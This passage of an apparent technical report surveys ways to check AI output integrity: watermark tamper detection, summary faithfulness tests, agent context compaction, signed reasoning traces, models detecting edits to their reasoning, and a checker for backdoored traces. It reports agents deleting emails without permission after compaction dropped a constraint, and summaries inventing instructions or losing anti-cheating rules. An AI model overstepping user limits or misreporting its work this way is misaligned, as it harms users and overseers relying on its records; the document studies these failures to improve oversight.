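The detector first has to find the blocks, which is difficult if an edit has removed or added an anchor. It therefore considers the many ways of dividing the text into blocks and gives each one a penalty. The penalty is the number of insertions, deletions and changed bits needed to make every block valid, plus the number of missing or altered anchors. If a forger deletes an anchor, leaving 14 bits in a row, reading them as two valid blocks with a missing anchor gives a penalty of 1, while reading them as one block with seven extra words gives a penalty of at least 7. The detector finds the division with the lowest penalty by dynamic programming,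 which means working through the text and reusing the best solution for each part. It then flags blocks with broken rules or damaged anchors. This takes less than a tenth of a second for 18 blocks.

### Detection rates and text quality

Deng and colleagues had three models answer 256 questions in about 18 blocks each, then edited between 20% and 80% of the blocks at random. The strength setting controls how strongly the software favours the required class. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model chooses between at each step, so lower perplexity means more natural text.

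| Model | Strength | Edited blocks found | Untouched blocks flagged | Perplexity (unmarked text) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 5 | 52.2% | 21.1% | 32.3 (2.0) |
| Qwen3-8B | 20 | 99.7% | 7.5% | 67.0 (2.0) |
| Mistral-7B | 5 | 54.4% | 21.2% | 15.8 (2.1) |
| Mistral-7B | 20 | 99.8% | 0.7% | 44.7 (2.1) |
| OPT-125M | 5 | 33.7% | 1.6% | 26.5 (3.2) |
| OPT-125M | 20 | 99.8% | 0.25% | 30.2 (3.2) |

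Finding about 99.7% of edited blocks with at most 7.6% false alarms requires the strongest setting, where perplexity is 9 to 34 times that of unmarked text. Asked why marathon runners tend to have small frames, Qwen3 cited "the typical demands of their sports" at a low setting and "competitive modesty" at the strongest. Deng and colleagues judge that both answers keep the central content, but the watermark seems to have introduced an error into the second answer before anyone tampered with it. Allowing many more words as anchors reduced perplexity at the strongest setting by 36% to 60%, but it also makes an edit more likely to create a false anchor.

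The random edits were also easier to find than real ones because each random replacement switched the word's class, whereas about half of real one-word replacements would not. When a language model made the edits, the detector found 91.9% of the edited blocks. It found every block whose classes had changed and missed nearly all the others.

Deng and colleagues also tested Xie and colleagues' patterns with Qwen3 at the strongest setting. The two-class pattern detected 38.6% of edited blocks with a 10.9% false alarm rate, and the four-class pattern detected 82.9% with a 13.8% rate. The comparison put the two-class pattern at a disadvantage because it flagged a token only if both pairs containing it broke the pattern. It would have missed the inserted "twice", since each token near it still had one pair that fit the pattern.

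These tests of Anchor-ECC used stored token IDs rather than the text a reader would receive, so they left out errors from re-splitting the text into tokens. Anchors should confine these errors to nearby blocks, but the errors could still raise the false-alarm rate.

### From block alarms to document alarms

A false-alarm rate of 7.6% per block sounds modest, but a document has many blocks. If each untouched block raises a false alarm with probability $f$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one alarm in $n$ blocks is

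$$1-(1-f)^n$$

For 20 blocks and $f=0.076$, this is $1-0.924^{20}$, or about 79%. Twenty blocks contain only 160 tokens, roughly a long paragraph.

| Model at the strongest setting | 20 untouched blocks | 100 untouched blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 79% | over 99.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 13% | 51% |
| OPT-125M | 5% | 22% |

Suppose 10 of 1,000 Qwen3 documents, each 20 blocks long, have been edited, and the detector catches every edit. It would flag those 10 and about 786 of the others, so only about 1 alarm in 80 would be genuine. Keeping false alarms to 1% of 20-block documents would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.05% per block.

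The independence assumption may be wrong. If false alarms cluster in a few difficult texts, fewer documents will have one, but the average number of alarms per document stays the same. Most of Qwen3's false alarms seem to come from the generation step. On average, 1.3 of the 18 blocks in an answer broke the rules before anyone edited it. A provider could reduce such alarms by running the detector on each answer and rewriting any blocks that break the rules before sending it.

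### A corrected comma and a changed figure

Even without false alarms, the detector would not separate tampering from benign edits. Deng and colleagues had a language model make benign edits to 36 texts, such as polishing the grammar, and malicious edits to another 36, such as distorting a claim or changing a source. At the strongest setting, the detector flagged 93.4% of the blocks with benign edits and 90.4% of those with malicious ones. For someone who accepts grammar corrections, most of the alarms on benign edits are false rejections.

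The same problem affects records of what AI agents do. *TrajMark* (Zeng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) protects the action logs of coding agents, which read, edit and test software. It places a robust owner mark in the agent's choices between similar ways of reading a file. It also adds read-only actions as fragile seals, each of which depends on a secret key and the actions before it. The seals detected 95.5% to 100% of single edits to the parts of the log they cover, which exclude full commands and their outputs. But a wrong key or an ordinary software failure could also trigger an alarm. Zeng and colleagues still prefer signed logs where the signatures can stay with the record.

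Deng and colleagues intend their alarms to direct a person or another program to the passages that need judging. This saves reading, but a flagged passage shows only the current wording. A nurse who sees "Give 50 mg daily" in a flagged block can't tell whether someone changed the dose or corrected the spelling of "daily". The nurse would need the original, which Lin and colleagues' design could recover in principle. If the provider has logged the original, it can find the edit without a watermark.

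## Checking a summary or paraphrase against its source

A verifier who has the original can compare it word by word with the received text. This will find a changed dose, but it is little help when someone has reworded or shortened the whole text. The verifier then needs a test of meaning, and paraphrases and summaries need different tests.

One text entails another if anyone who accepts the first must also accept the second. In *Focus On Facts*, Adeola (2026) writes $F(T)$ for the set of facts a text $T$ expresses. A paraphrase $P$ of a source $X$ should entail the source and follow from it, so $F(P)=F(X)$. A summary $S$ only has to follow from the source, so $F(S)\subseteq F(X)$.

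Suppose an engineer's log contains these two sentences:

```
The test failed twice. The test passed after we raised the time limit.
```

A colleague summarises this as "The test passed." The log supports every word, so the summary meets the condition $F(S)\subseteq F(X)$. But a manager who reads only the summary will probably assume, wrongly, that the test passed under the usual conditions. Omission can therefore be a form of tampering, since it can make a text convey something its source did not. Anyone allowed to summarise is also allowed to leave things out, which may be why the European Commission requires a mark on AI summaries but not on AI translations. A good summary must also omit only facts that would not have changed what the reader does.

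### Counting shared words

The simplest methods count the words that two texts share. BLEU, a score originally for machine translation, takes every run of $n$ words in the new text and calculates the share $p_n$ that also occur in the original. It then combines these shares:

$$\text{BLEU}=\text{BP}\cdot\exp\Big(\sum_{n=1}^{N}w_n\log p_n\Big)$$

where the weights $w_n$ add up to 1. BP is a penalty for short texts. It equals $e^{1-r/c}$ if the new text has $c$ words and the original has a larger number $r$, and 1 otherwise. BLEU usually counts runs of up to four words. With runs of one and two words and equal weights, the score is $\text{BP}\sqrt{p_1p_2}$, and four versions of the log score as follows:

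| Version | Score | Score without the length penalty |
|---|---|---|
| The test failed twice. The test never passed after we raised the time limit. | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| The test failed once. The test passed after we raised the time limit. | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| With a longer time limit, the test passed on its third try. | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| The test passed. | 0.04 | 1.00 |

The faithful paraphrase scores far below the versions with a negation and a wrong number, so any threshold that accepts it accepts them too. The misleading summary fails only because of the length penalty, without which it gets a perfect score. An honest summary of three words would fail for the same reason.

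Word overlap works better for a coarser question. In *iSeal*, Xiong, Wu and colleagues (2025) use BLEU to test whether an online service is running a stolen copy of a language model. The owner trains the model to answer certain coded inputs with known texts. A thief may delete or reword parts of those answers, which would defeat an exact comparison, so the checker counts an answer as a match if its BLEU score against the known text is above a threshold. To set the threshold, Xiong and colleagues measure the scores of models with and without the special training, fit a bell curve to each group, and use the score at which the curves cross.

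They also add an error-correcting code to the known texts. If the code lengthens a text from $n$ symbols to $N$, the checker can repair up to $\lfloor(N-n)/2\rfloor$ wrong symbols, or 10 if 40 symbols become 60. They report a 100% success rate against more than ten attacks, including word deletion, synonym replacement and paraphrasing. A changed number in an answer doesn't matter here, because the score only has to distinguish damaged copies of a known text from an unrelated model's output.

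### Comparing embeddings

An embedding model is a neural network that turns each text into a list of numbers, providing a learned distance between texts. Cosine similarity measures how closely two of these lists point in the same direction, with a maximum of 1. A similarity threshold is useful only if harmless rewordings score higher than harmful edits, and recent tests found close to the opposite.

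Adeola had a language model write two versions of each of 83,263 short texts: a rewrite that kept every fact, and a near-copy with one fact altered, such as a magnesium surface that became a beryllium one. On 8,327 texts set aside for testing, a small embedding model rated the altered copy closer to the original 99.58% of the time. The rewrites were about five times as long as the originals, which lowered their similarity scores, but even where the rewrite had grown least, the altered copy scored higher on average. Training the embedding model on such examples cut the error rate to 70.6%.

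Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, audited a check in a working agent system that was meant to detect when rewriting an instruction changed its meaning. The check raised an alarm if the similarity between the two versions fell below 0.60. It passed all 56 harmful edits and all 15 faithful rewordings. Changing "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" left the similarity at 0.96.

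A different threshold would not have made the check work. The table gives the chance that a harmful edit scored as less similar to the original than a faithful rewording did. Guessing would give 50%.

| Harmful edit | First set of texts | Separately written set |
|---|---|---|
| "Must" weakened to "should" | 0% | 12.5% |
| Quantity or unit changed | 16.0% | 6.7% |
| Negation | 43.3% | 44.2% |
| Constraint deleted | 48.0% | 46.7% |

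The larger of these sets has only 30 harmful edits and 10 faithful rewordings, but the pattern has a simple explanation. Negating an instruction or changing its figure takes only a word or two, while rewording it faithfully usually means replacing most of the words. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), inserting "very well" into a long sentence about research grants gave a similarity of 0.96, while a negation gave 0.98.

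Embeddings do hold some information about meaning. When Frias compared reversals with paraphrases that shared as many words with the original, the two best models told them apart 79% to 90% of the time. But the best threshold for separating them changed with the amount of shared wording. Frias used a different collection of texts to fit a correction for shared wording, which scored 75% on the first set in the table and 53% on the separately written one.

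Shortening the log to "The test passed" is like the constraint deletions in the table, on which the similarity score did no better than guessing. Training a model to notice such deletions can make it worse at judging summaries. Adeola's trained model penalises any missing fact, as a test for paraphrases should, but training reduced the correlation between its scores and experts' ratings of how well news summaries matched their sources from 0.21 to 0.02.

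### Testing each claim for entailment

A more careful method splits the summary into separate claims and tests each one with an entailment model, a neural network trained to predict whether one text follows from another. The claim "The test never passed" contradicts the log, so a good entailment model should reject it. It should probably also reject "The test failed once", even though that is literally true of a test that failed twice.

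Long sources need an extra step because many entailment models can read only short texts. Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, retrieve the passages most similar to each summary sentence $s_j$, score the sentence against each passage $d_{j,k}$ with a metric $M$, and keep the best result. The score for a summary of $m$ sentences is the average:

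$$\text{score}(S)=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\max_k M(s_j,d_{j,k})$$

Averaging sentence scores can hide a serious error. If 19 sentences score 1 and a sentence with the wrong dose scores 0, the summary still scores 0.95. A verifier checking for tampering should therefore look at the lowest sentence score.

Mujahid and colleagues tested six metrics on summaries of stories, court judgments and scientific papers. They had GPT-4o change each summary in seven ways that should not affect its accuracy, such as replacing words with synonyms or turning a statement into an equivalent negation ("The test passed" becomes "The test did not fail"). All six metrics' scores changed to some degree. UniEval performed poorly on the equivalent negations in all three kinds of document. MiniCheck, whose largest version ranked highest on the LLM-AggreFact benchmark for this task, was much steadier but also performed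 poorly on these negations in legal texts. With a fixed pass mark, such drops in score would cause false rejections.

Entailment models can also wrongly accept harmful edits. Frias tried one in place of the failed similarity check. The model ranked harmful edits below faithful ones 83% of the time on the first set of texts, but only 53% on the separately written set.

Some claim-splitting methods check each claim against outside knowledge instead of the source. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) used four of them to compare summaries by people and by language models, and the human summaries scored 0.04 to 0.13 higher on average. These methods would pass a true statement that the source does not contain, but someone who wants to know what the engineer's log recorded would still count that statement as an addition.

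### Finding what a summary left out

A perfect entailment model would accept "The test passed" as a summary of a log that also records failures, because the claim follows from the log. Checking the log's claims against the summary would reveal the missing failures, but this check would also reject every honest summary, since all summaries leave something out.

Omissions appear to be more common than unsupported statements in AI summaries. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 147 AI summaries of medical charts in which clinicians found 46 omissions and 5 unsupported statements. In an evaluation of emergency department summaries written by GPT-4, an older model, 47% had omissions and 42% had unsupported statements.

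In *COVERAGE-TRACE*, Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) measured how well different methods detect a single missing fact in a summary. They made 80 pairs of meeting summaries. One summary in each pair lacked a fact such as a quantity, a qualification or the reason for a decision. The table gives the chance that a method rated a summary with an omission as more suspicious than one without.

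| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Exact match of the fact's wording | 51.2% |
| Share of the fact's words present | 60.9% |
| Entailment of the fact by the summary | 64.0% |
| Eight votes by a language model | 55.2% |
| Karkehabadi and colleagues' method | 76.4% to 82.5% |

Their method alters the fact in the source and measures how much less probable the summary becomes to a language model. For a summary with tokens $s_1,\dots,s_T$, a source $X$ and an altered source $X'$, the change is

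$$\Delta=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\log p(s_t\mid X,s_{<t})-\log p(s_t\mid X',s_{<t})\big]$$

Suppose the altered log has "replaced the cable" instead of "raised the time limit". The summary "The test passed once it had more time" becomes much less probable, but the probability of "The test passed" should barely change. A small $\Delta$ therefore suggests that the summary left the fact out.

The probability also shifts when someone rewords the source without changing its meaning. After Karkehabadi and colleagues corrected for this, their scores dropped to between 59% and 62%, about the same as the entailment method. Someone also has to specify which fact their method should look for.

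To learn which facts matter, Lin and colleagues trained a model on 5,000 hospital admissions to predict which sentences in a patient's notes a doctor would carry over into the summary. For a new summary, the system takes the 100 highest-ranked sentences, and a language model checks whether the summary covers each one. In a blinded review, two clinicians assessed the system's top ten candidate omissions for each of 25 summaries written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one clinician confirmed an average of 5.6 per summary as meaningful omissions, compared with 3.3 for a system that used a language model to judge importance. The approach needs a long record of good human summaries, which few fields outside medicine have.

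### Model judges with a checklist

A verifier can also give both texts to a general language model and ask it to list every figure that differs, every statement that the summary adds or contradicts, and every omission that would affect a reader. The request for differing figures should catch "failed once", and the request for contradictions should catch "never passed". Only the request for omissions can catch "The test passed", because that summary contains no wrong figure and adds nothing.

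The checklist can also separate serious errors from trivial ones. *From Outliers to Errors* (2026) describes a panel of three models that judges translations of Buddhist texts from Pali. The panel's instructions define a major error as one that would make a reader misunderstand, for example, who did what, whether the text affirmed or denied something, or what the correct number was. Other differences count as minor errors or valid variation.

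Judges are less reliable on omissions than on visible errors. Karkehabadi and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-14B eight times whether a summary had left something out, and the result was little better than guessing, though this is a fairly small model. Lin and colleagues compared GPT-5-mini with two clinicians at labeling whether a summary covered each sentence of a patient's notes. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the model's agreement with the clinicians was 0.45 and 0.41, while the clinicians' agreement with each other was 0.65.

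In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge of answers to legal questions agreed with people 88.3% of the time, but it often accepted generic answers that lacked a required detail, such as the name of the responsible ministry. The summary "The test passed" is similarly generic.

Many judges also lean towards acceptance. *SLMJury* (2026) found that 60% to 65% of its three best small judges' errors on mathematics and reasoning problems came from accepting wrong answers. In *RUMBA* (2026), a benchmark for memory in Russian-language assistants, 77% of the relevant errors by DeepSeek-R1 were too generous, but 64% of those by a judge called POLLUX were too harsh. A verifier therefore has to measure which way a particular judge leans before relying on that judge.

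A forger can exploit a lenient judge by writing many versions of a summary and keeping one that passes. Harel-Canada and colleagues' attacks on text watermarks had a similar effect, because they kept only edits that a model judge had approved, including those it approved by mistake.

Using several judges can catch more misleading summaries. If three judges each pass a misleading summary 10% of the time and their mistakes are independent, all three will pass it only 0.1% of the time. But models that share a bias towards acceptance will often make the same mistake. Requiring all three to accept a summary also increases false rejections, as requiring a match on two perceptual hashes does.

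Frias recommends using judges only for the kinds of edit they have shown they can catch, and testing them on texts that their designers did not write. A designer can also require the judge to quote the source passage that supports each claim. An ordinary program can then confirm that the quotation appears in the source, but not that the summary included everything that mattered.

### Asking whether a reader would decide the same

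A more direct test of omission is to answer the same question from both texts and compare the answers. Both the log and the summary show that the test passed. But if the question is whether the code can be released with the old time limit, a reader of the log would say no, because the test failed twice under that limit, while a reader of the summary would probably say yes. The summary is therefore adequate for someone who only needs to know whether the test passed, but misleading for someone deciding whether to release with the old limit.

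MED-OMIT, an earlier medical system that Lin and colleagues describe, applies this idea to notes of conversations between doctors and patients. It lists the facts a note left out and weights each one by how much its absence changes a simulated list of possible diagnoses. These weights depend on which decision is being tested, because a missing allergy might not change the possible diagnoses but still matter greatly when the doctor prescribes a drug.

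No summary can give the right answer to every question. *KVMem* (2026), a design for agents' memory, explains why. Let $C(H)$ be the summary of a history $H$. Since summaries discard information, there can be two histories with

$$C(H_1)=C(H_2),\qquad H_1\neq H_2$$

and nobody can answer a question about the difference from the summary alone. A log of a test that passed at the first attempt could also have the summary "The test passed".

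The people relying on a summary have to decide which questions it must answer. A forger who knows those questions can leave out something they don't cover. To make this harder, a verifier can write some of the questions after receiving the summary, based on the original text.

Some omissions are predictable enough to put on such a list. *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (2025), on detecting misinformation, gives the example of leaving out comparative figures to exaggerate or play down a statistic. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) studied misleading previews of news articles and found that missing background was the main cause, and that adding a little often prevented the wrong inference. For the log, six more words would be enough: "The test passed after we raised the time limit."

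### Agents' summaries of their own work

AI agents regularly summarise their own work. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and an agent that works for hours can exceed it. Its software then has a model summarise the work so far, and the agent continues from the summary. This process, called compaction, shortens the record by 90% to 99%, according to *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026). If the engineer's log belonged to such an agent and the summary kept only "The test passed", the agent might release the software with the old time limit.

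*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tracked whether summaries kept three rules against cheating in a task where agents rebuild a program from scratch. On average, the first summary lacked 0.92 of the three rules and the tenth lacked 1.93, although the model had been told to keep constraints. Models differed widely, with GPT-5.3-Codex's summaries lacking an average of 2.73 rules and Claude Opus 4.6's lacking 0.51. The agents' task scores often stayed the same, so a developer who looked only at scores would not have noticed the loss.

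They also examined 44 real coding sessions containing 269 instructions from users. The next summary kept 81% of them. It lost 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. Agents can often recover the purpose of a program from its files, but an instruction not to touch something may exist only in the conversation.

*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports much heavier losses, with summaries keeping only 17% of the inserted constraints. The experiments mostly used smaller models and usually stated each constraint once, at the start of a very long history, which may explain much of the difference. In one experiment, a user asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act without permission. Before compaction, the agent deleted nothing in 100 sessions. After compaction, it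 deleted emails without permission in 30 of 100 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had dropped the constraint.

Wang and colleagues also ran a same-decision check. They put a question with two possible answers, one of which respected the constraint, to a model with the full history and to a model with the summary. To measure how much of the constraint's effect survived, they calculated

$$ER=\frac{c_{\text{summary}}-c_{\text{none}}}{c_{\text{restored}}-c_{\text{none}}}$$

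where each $c$ is the share of answers that respect the constraint. The model has the summary in $c_{\text{summary}}$, a full history that never contained the constraint in $c_{\text{none}}$, and a summary with the constraint added back in $c_{\text{restored}}$. In the tests with tool-using agents, $c_{\text{summary}}$ was 54.4% and $c_{\text{restored}}$ was 98.4%. If a model that had never seen the constraint would respect it half the time by chance, only about 9% of its effect survived.

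Summaries can also add information that is not in the source. Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, checked 26,881 entries in agents' summaries for a source in the agent's records. They found no source for 3.4% of exact identifiers, such as file names, and 67.7% of to-do list items. These figures are upper limits because the automated judge tended to miss some support. In one task, a user asked the agent to send a friend film titles "as per their request". The summary turned this into an instruction to send the film list, and the agent sent every title, including ones the friend had not asked for. In 29 of 35 failed runs, the agent followed an entry in a summary.

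Min and Chen fix this by deleting entries that have no source, which raised the share of tasks that agents solved in all three attempts by 2.1% to 8.9%. Like the entailment tests, this method checks for support, so it can remove an invented instruction but can't restore a missing one. To preserve instructions that a summary might drop, Wang and colleagues use a small model to copy constraints from each user message into a separate list kept with the summary. The list kept more than 90% of the constraints, and the share of answers that respected them rose from about 54% to 93–96%.

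A summary can be checked later only if the original is kept because, as *Beyond Compaction* (2026) points out, nobody can detect a summary's errors from the summary alone. Salle and colleagues saved the full history to a file that the agent could consult. This did not improve the agents' scores, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score on one benchmark fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. But the file could still help a person who investigates the agent's work afterwards. If the system signs a hash of the history when it writes the summary, the investigator can use an exact check to confirm that the history is intact, then search it for answers to questions that nobody had thought of at the time. Readers who are shown only a summary in place of a model's hidden reasoning can't do this because they don't have the original.

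## Signatures and edits on reasoning traces

When a language model calls a tool, it pauses until it gets the result. The developer's program runs the tool and sends the result back with everything the model needs to continue, including its reasoning trace. The trace therefore passes through a computer that the model's provider doesn't control, where someone could edit it. Anthropic and OpenAI both encrypt the trace before sending it, and users see either a summary of it or nothing.

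### What the signature on a thinking block covers

Developers receive Claude's reasoning in thinking blocks. Each block has a readable field and a signature field, according to Anthropic's developer guide *Thinking*. The readable field holds a summary by a different model, though newer Claude models leave it empty unless the developer asks for one. The signature field holds an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. When the developer's program returns the block, Anthropic's server checks that Claude generated it and decrypts the copy so that Claude can continue from its original reasoning. If a developer has modified a block, the server returns an error, according to Anthropic's *Understanding the context window*.

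The check doesn't show that the summary is accurate. If the other model's summary leaves out something important, as "The test passed" did for the engineer's log, the signature is still valid because the encrypted text is intact. The text in the readable field may not come from Anthropic either. If a developer types something into the field when it's empty, the server ignores it, so a saved transcript can show a genuine signature next to "reasoning" that no model wrote.

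Anthropic tells developers not to interpret the signature field, and its own servers check it. To an outsider, the signature is therefore more like a message authentication code than a digital signature that anyone can verify. A user who saves a block as evidence of what Claude was thinking would need Anthropic to decrypt it. A court would then have to trust Anthropic's account of the contents, because Anthropic could also make a different valid block.

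OpenAI's *Reasoning models* guide describes a similar arrangement. OpenAI hides the raw reasoning, offers a summary on request, and asks developers who manage the conversation themselves to return the recent items "untouched". It now includes the encrypted reasoning by default. The guide describes encryption but no signature. Even so, the cryptographer Matthew Green reported in *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026) that both companies' services rejected every altered block but accepted unaltered ones reused in other sessions and accounts.

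### Tying the reasoning to its conversation

An intact reasoning block can mislead if the conversation around it has changed. Suppose a user approves a test run and Claude reasons, "The user has approved this, so I can go ahead." If someone later rewrites the user's message to approve deleting a database, the same reasoning will seem to justify the deletion.

Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a prefix check that now guards against this on the company's newest models. The server accepts a block only if the developer's standing instructions, the list of tools and every earlier message are the same as when Claude wrote the block. The check applies to all accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On four other models, it applies only to accounts created since 31 August 2026.

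| Change to the stored conversation | What the server does |
|---|---|
| New message added at the end | Accepts the earlier blocks |
| Earlier message, instructions or tools changed | Returns an error, or drops the later blocks if the developer has chosen that |
| Switch to a model that can't read the blocks | Drops them without an error |
| Move to an unlinked account, on some models | Drops them without an error |

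Anthropic added the check mainly to protect Claude's hidden reasoning, rather than to prevent tampering. A support article, also called *Preserved thinking*, says people were altering conversations to extract this reasoning and train other models on it. The article acknowledges that developers also have legitimate reasons to rewrite earlier turns. For example, their programs may shorten a long history, insert reminders or change the available tools. The prefix check cannot distinguish these edits from an attack.

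To avoid these false rejections, Anthropic offers approved ways to make the same edits. Developers can have its servers shorten the history, or add and remove tools without changing earlier messages. They can also let the servers drop the affected blocks and report which ones were dropped. Claude then continues without that reasoning and may use many more tokens to make up for it.

Removing a password from an old message is harder to support. Anthropic tells developers to delete all of Claude's thinking blocks after the password first appears. A redactable signature would not fully solve this, because those blocks might repeat the password, and developers can't search encrypted text for it.

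Even an exact check can reject thinking blocks that nobody has changed. On 23 January 2026, users who received blocks through one cloud platform and returned them through another got invalid-signature errors, according to Anthropic's *Elevated errors* (2026). Anthropic fixed the fault for new requests within hours, but warned that blocks from an eight-hour period might still fail on other platforms.

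### Signing a branching conversation

Outsiders could check a transcript for themselves if the provider signed it with an ordinary public-key signature. Xing and colleagues designed VCT for this purpose. Their system hashes each question together with its answer. In simplified form, the hash of pair $i$ is

$$h_i=H(q_i\,\|\,a_i\,\|\,m_i\,\|\,h_{i-1})$$

where $q_i$ is the question, $a_i$ the answer, $m_i$ other data about the exchange and $h_{i-1}$ the hash of the previous pair. Changing the first answer changes $h_1$, and therefore every later hash as well.

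A user may edit an old question or ask for a different answer, and in an ordinary log, the replacement would look like tampering. VCT starts a new branch instead. If the user regenerates the second answer, the new question-answer pair gets its own hash, also computed from $h_1$, and the old pair stays in the record. A hash tree combines the last hash of every branch into one root for the conversation, and another tree combines the conversations into one root for the account. The user and the server both sign the account root.

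Deleting a conversation puts a marker in its place in the tree, so the record still contains evidence of the earlier state. If a dishonest server shows different histories to a user's phone and laptop, the two devices can compare their signed roots and use the conflicting signatures as proof. In a Python prototype, the cryptographic operations took from under a millisecond to a few milliseconds, and storage for 21 kilobytes of text increased by 0.9%.

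To share part of a conversation, VCT copies the chosen pairs into a new chain, and the user and server both sign its last hash. The recipient recomputes that hash and checks the two signatures. This prevents the server from swapping, reordering or dropping anything after both have signed.

But suppose an engineer's conversation has three pairs. In the first, the assistant reports that a test failed twice. In the second, it raises the time limit and the test passes. In the third, it answers a request for a one-line status report with "The test passed." If the engineer shares only the third pair, the new chain has one link, and both signatures are valid. The manager who receives it can't tell from those checks that two pairs are missing, because a short chain is just as valid as a long one. The server could refuse to sign a misleading selection, but that would require judging which omissions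 mislead.

The original chain would reveal more. If the engineer sent the third pair with $h_2$, the manager could compute $h_3$, check that it belongs to the signed account, and see that something came before it, just as the hospital's redacted order showed that a line was missing. The manager still would not know what the earlier pairs contained, or whether the engineer had regenerated the answer ten times and shared the most favourable one. To find out, the manager would need the whole conversation, with all its branches.

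A VCT pair contains the user's question and the model's response, so hidden reasoning would have to be handled separately. Before signing each pair, a provider could add a hash of the reasoning mixed with random bytes, which would prevent others from guessing the reasoning from the hash. The provider could then keep the reasoning secret, but if it later gave an investigator a different version, the hashes would not match.

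### Whether models notice edits to their reasoning

Anyone who runs an open model on their own computer can write anything into its reasoning, with no server to reject it. The model itself might detect the change, which would provide a check that needs no signature or stored copy of the original. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* on four open models: GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-235B.

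The models first worked through 198 graduate-level science questions, 200 questions from a broad academic test called MMLU-Pro, and 30 problems from a 2025 mathematics competition. To measure how well the models detected edits, the researchers altered a random half of the traces and put each trace back as if the model had just written it. They warned the model that someone might or might not have altered the trace. In an earlier trial without this warning, the models did no better than guessing and did not comment on the edits.

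In some tests, the model received a finished trace and was asked for a verdict. In others, it received the first half of a trace, which might have been altered, and was asked to complete the reasoning, mention any sign of modification and answer the question.

| Edit | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Insert one irrelevant sentence | Finished and half traces | Easiest edit to detect |
| Delete the last half | Finished traces | Mostly not significantly better than guessing on the science and academic questions |
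| Replace with another model's trace | Finished and half traces | Near or modestly above chance, and often below it in half traces |
| Paraphrase everything | Half traces | Often below chance |
| Delete one step | Finding the edit | Low single-digit accuracy |
| Paraphrase one step | Finding the edit | Low single-digit accuracy |

A model that always answers "not modified" scores 50% here, since half the traces are unaltered. Accuracy near 50% therefore doesn't show whether a model missed the edits or raised false alarms. The models did best on the mathematics problems, but there were only 30 of those, so a model needs 21 correct answers (70%) for its score to differ significantly from guessing. With 200 questions, it needs 114 (57%).

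For the last two rows of the table and for the inserted sentence, Napa and colleagues altered every trace, told the models what kind of edit to look for, and asked where it was. On the academic questions, the models' success at locating the inserted sentence ranged from 42.5% (GPT-OSS) to 89.5% (Qwen). The sentence was always about the Amazon rainforest and carbon absorption, which stands out in a chemistry calculation. When the researchers instead inserted a sentence that was relevant to the problem but didn't follow from the previous step, which a forger would be much more likely to write, detection in half traces fell well below chance.

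In the rare cases where models detected an edit, they relied on irregularities it left in the trace, so they have little to notice when an edit leaves none. Kimi found a deleted step because the trace considered options A to G and then skipped to I. It found a paraphrased step because that was the only option without the words "This means".

The models were also no better at spotting changes to their own reasoning than to another model's. On the academic questions, none of the differences was statistically significant, and two of the four models did slightly better on other models' traces. A model that recognised its own way of thinking should have done better on its own traces. Napa and colleagues conclude that the models were noticing general oddities in the reasoning.

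An earlier, informal study by Cywiński and colleagues (2025) found similar results with DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B on 500 mathematics problems. According to Napa and colleagues' summary, the models rarely mentioned edits but were more likely to notice those that contradicted their instructions or affected a decision. That might help catch a forger who changes a conclusion, but Napa and colleagues did not test such edits separately.

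All these results come from open models. The leading commercial services don't let outsiders insert text into a model's reasoning, so Napa and colleagues couldn't test the models they thought most likely to succeed. They also ran each example only once and didn't train the models to detect edits. Newer or specially trained models may do better. A stored hash would already catch all six kinds of edit, but it would also reject a harmless paraphrase.

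### Checking whether each step follows

*TraceGuard* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026) trains small models to check another model's reasoning before anyone acts on its answer. It targets backdoors, hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a model or its instructions and that a particular trigger sets off. An exact check can't detect these, because the model really did write the corrupted trace.

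Their checker labels each step $z_t$ as supported if it follows from the question $x$ and the earlier steps:

$$\{x,z_1,\dots,z_{t-1}\}\models z_t$$

Otherwise the step is unsupported, and the first unsupported step is where the reasoning went wrong. In one example, the correct calculation is $813-125$, but a corrupted trace has $813+125$. Nothing in the question supports the plus sign. A later step correctly computes the sum as 938 but rests on that false premise, so the checker has to track the error through later steps. After its first stage of training, the checker missed the plus sign because of the reassuring words around it, then accepted the sum. A second stage rewarded it for identifying exactly which steps were wrong.

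Guo and colleagues tested the checkers on 4,100 traces. The attacks planted an unauthorised rule, hid a rule behind a trigger, or made the model choose its answer first and justify it afterwards. The F1 scores in the table count a verdict only if every step in the trace has the right label.

| Checker | Hidden trigger | Unauthorised rule | Answer chosen first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, no special training | 32.2% | 42.2% | 40.1% |
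| Qwen3-4B, no special training | 50.7% | 69.1% | 60.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained | 91.0% | 94.4% | 95.0% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra with instructions | 99.6% | 99.9% | 99.6% |

GPT-OSS-20B did better on individual steps, with F1 scores of 74% to 78%, but one mislabelled step fails a whole trace. The much larger GPT-5.6-Terra got almost everything right with instructions alone. The main advantages of the trained 4-billion-parameter model are that it is fast and that a company can run it without sending private reasoning to an outside service.

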